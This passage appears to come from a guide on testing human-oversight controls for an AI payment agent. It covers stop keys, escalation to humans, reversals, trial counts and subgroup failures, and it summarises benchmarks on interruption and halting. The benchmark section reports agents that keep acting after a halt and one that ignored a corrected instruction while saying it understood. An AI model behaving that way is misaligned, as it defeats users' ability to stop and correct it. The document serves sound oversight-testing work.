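A provider can improve almost any of these figures by leaving people out of the denominator, so it should decide which people to include before testing begins.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What the denominator must include |
|---|---|---|
| People who reached a human | Those who reached one ÷ those who wanted one | People who hung up or never found the exit |
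| Time from request to human | Share of requests that reach someone with authority within 15 minutes | Requests that never got through |
| Time from stop to last action | Keypress to the last action that takes effect; report the longest time and any later actions | Stops that failed |
| Planted errors refused | Wrong actions the user refused ÷ wrong actions planted | Errors the user never heard about, also shown separately |
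| Actions reversed in full | Actions completely put right ÷ actions somebody asked to reverse | Requests the provider turned down or couldn't carry out |

The table reports the share of people who reached a human within a time limit, because an average waiting time can't include those who never reached one. US Social Security's published average had a related fault, since it counted many callbacks as zero wait.

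A reversal counts as full only if it also removes the side effects. If Joan gets her $90 back but still owes a $15 late fee that the mistake caused, the reversal is partial.

### What a low escalation rate can hide

Suppose 4% of callers reach a human. That could mean good service, with few callers needing one, or a hidden exit. The rate combines two quantities:

escalation rate = share who wanted a human × share of those who reached one

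The share of people who reach a human is 4% if 5% wanted one and 80% of them got through, and also if 20% wanted one and only 20% of them got through.

The provider can look for signs of the hidden exit in its logs, such as repeated presses of zero, hang-ups after an error message and people who phone again the next day. Outsiders could make the same check with the records that New York City's proposal would require. A more reliable method is an experiment in which a random half of callers first hear the option to reach a human. If the escalation rate rises from 4% to 5% in that half, few callers were missing the exit, but if it rises to 16%, many were. Some of the extra callers might have managed alone, so the provider should also compare how many in each half had their problem solved.

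This experiment misses users who never phone, and a background agent may have many of them. To find them, the provider has to call users at random and ask whether they had wanted to speak to someone. If one in five had, the provider would need about 300 completed calls to find 60 of them.

### How many trials are enough

If a control fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still consistent with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%. For 60 trials,

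p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

so a stop key that worked 60 times out of 60 could still fail about once in twenty uses. To claim a failure rate below 1%, the provider needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

which means 299 trials without a failure. A quick approximation is 3/n, which medical researchers use when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that they should also ask how thoroughly anyone looked, and the same applies to a tester who reads only the agent's own log.

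A single failure weakens the result considerably. With one failure in 60 trials, the true failure rate could be nearly 8%, and supporting a claim that it is at most 1% would take 473 trials with only one failure.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten attempts by each of six people are weaker evidence than one attempt by each of 60 people, because a person who can't hear the recording will fail every time. Similarly, 300 stops at the same point in a task leave every other point untested.

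### Failure hidden in an average

Even a large test can mislead if most of the participants find the phone easy. These invented results are for stopping a payment unaided:

| Group | Tested | Succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70, reads well | 240 | 236 | 98% |
| 70 or over, reads well | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Reads little, any age | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Everyone | 300 | 281 | 94% |

A manager who saw only the overall figure of 94% would approve a control that nearly half the people who read little couldn't use. If the provider had recruited by email, it would probably have missed that group altogether, and the overall figure would have risen to 96%.

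The sample-size rule applies to each group separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, applies it this way to age and gender subgroups. Even if all 20 people who read little had succeeded, their true failure rate could still have been as high as 14%. A provider that wants to claim a failure rate below 5% for people like Joan needs to test about 60 of them without a failure, however many younger people it has tested. Those 60 should be both older and poor readers, since the two difficulties may be worse together.

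### Benchmarks for interruption and asking

Several recent benchmarks test whether agents respond properly to people. They can help a provider choose a model, but they usually replace the person with something much easier to deal with.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents InterruptBench, which adds to, corrects or withdraws parts of an instruction while an agent is working on one of 165 web tasks. After an addition, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of tasks within 30 further actions. Newer models would probably do better. In one failure, a user changed the starting point of a journey, but the agent left the old one in the form and gave the wrong travel time. If Joan changed the account for a payment, the tester should therefore check the account on the payment order, even if the agent says it understood. An AI model wrote the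 interruptions and the researchers checked them, so each was a clear message with useful information. None simply told the agent to stop or undo its work.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests mid-task halts by counting the commands an agent runs after receiving one. The task is a harmless server check, and the test measures whether the model obeys the halt, so it can't replace a test of an enforced stop.

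*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) used 156 scenarios to test when ten models ask before acting. All ten asked less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate was 47.5% when judging and 4.2% when carrying out tasks. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a provider should test its agent on real tasks instead of asking what it would do. The three models tested with explicit rules followed them in at least 97% of cases, which supports giving Joan's agent a definite cap. The human judgements came from three computer science students. Every question the agents asked while carrying out tasks got the same scripted "yes", so the study can't show whether a user would have caught a mistake.

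*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides three to five obstacles in each coding or database task and scores whether the agent asks about them without asking needless questions. *Gaia2* (2026) adds timed events and requests that are ambiguous or impossible, which is closer to background work. *ElderBench* (2026) bases its smartphone tasks on instructions from 28 people in China aged 59 to 84. This makes the requests more realistic, but it doesn't show whether the people who gave the instructions could stop the agent from carrying them out.

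An agent could do well on all of these and Joan could still fail to stop it because she misses its calls, mistakes them for a scam or presses the wrong key.

### Acceptance tests for Joan's agent

The pass marks below are judgements. No failures in 300 trials supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, while three failures in 60 trials would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 12%. The last test is for the electricity company.

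| Test | Trials | Pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop payments at every point in a task | 300 stops, spread over all the points | Confirmation within ten seconds, and no new order reaches the bank after it | Don't launch |
| Stop a payment by phone without help | 60 people over 70 who read little and own basic phones | 57 succeed on the first call | Change the recording and test new people |
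| Refuse planted errors | The same 60 people, three wrong and three correct payments each | They refuse at least 70% of wrong payments and at most 3% of correct ones | Lower the caps and recalculate when to call |
| Reach a human who can hold a payment | 60 unannounced drills across staffed hours | 57 within 15 minutes | Add staff or give clerks more authority |
| Find people who wanted a human | 300 users phoned at random | At least 95% of those who wanted one got through | Announce the exit first |
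| Reverse mistaken payments | Every request in the first six months | Full refund, confirmed by the bank, whenever the agent broke a limit | Suspend that type of payment |
| Dispute a disconnection | 300 simulated disputes at the electricity company | No disconnection before a person decides | Have staff approve every disconnection |
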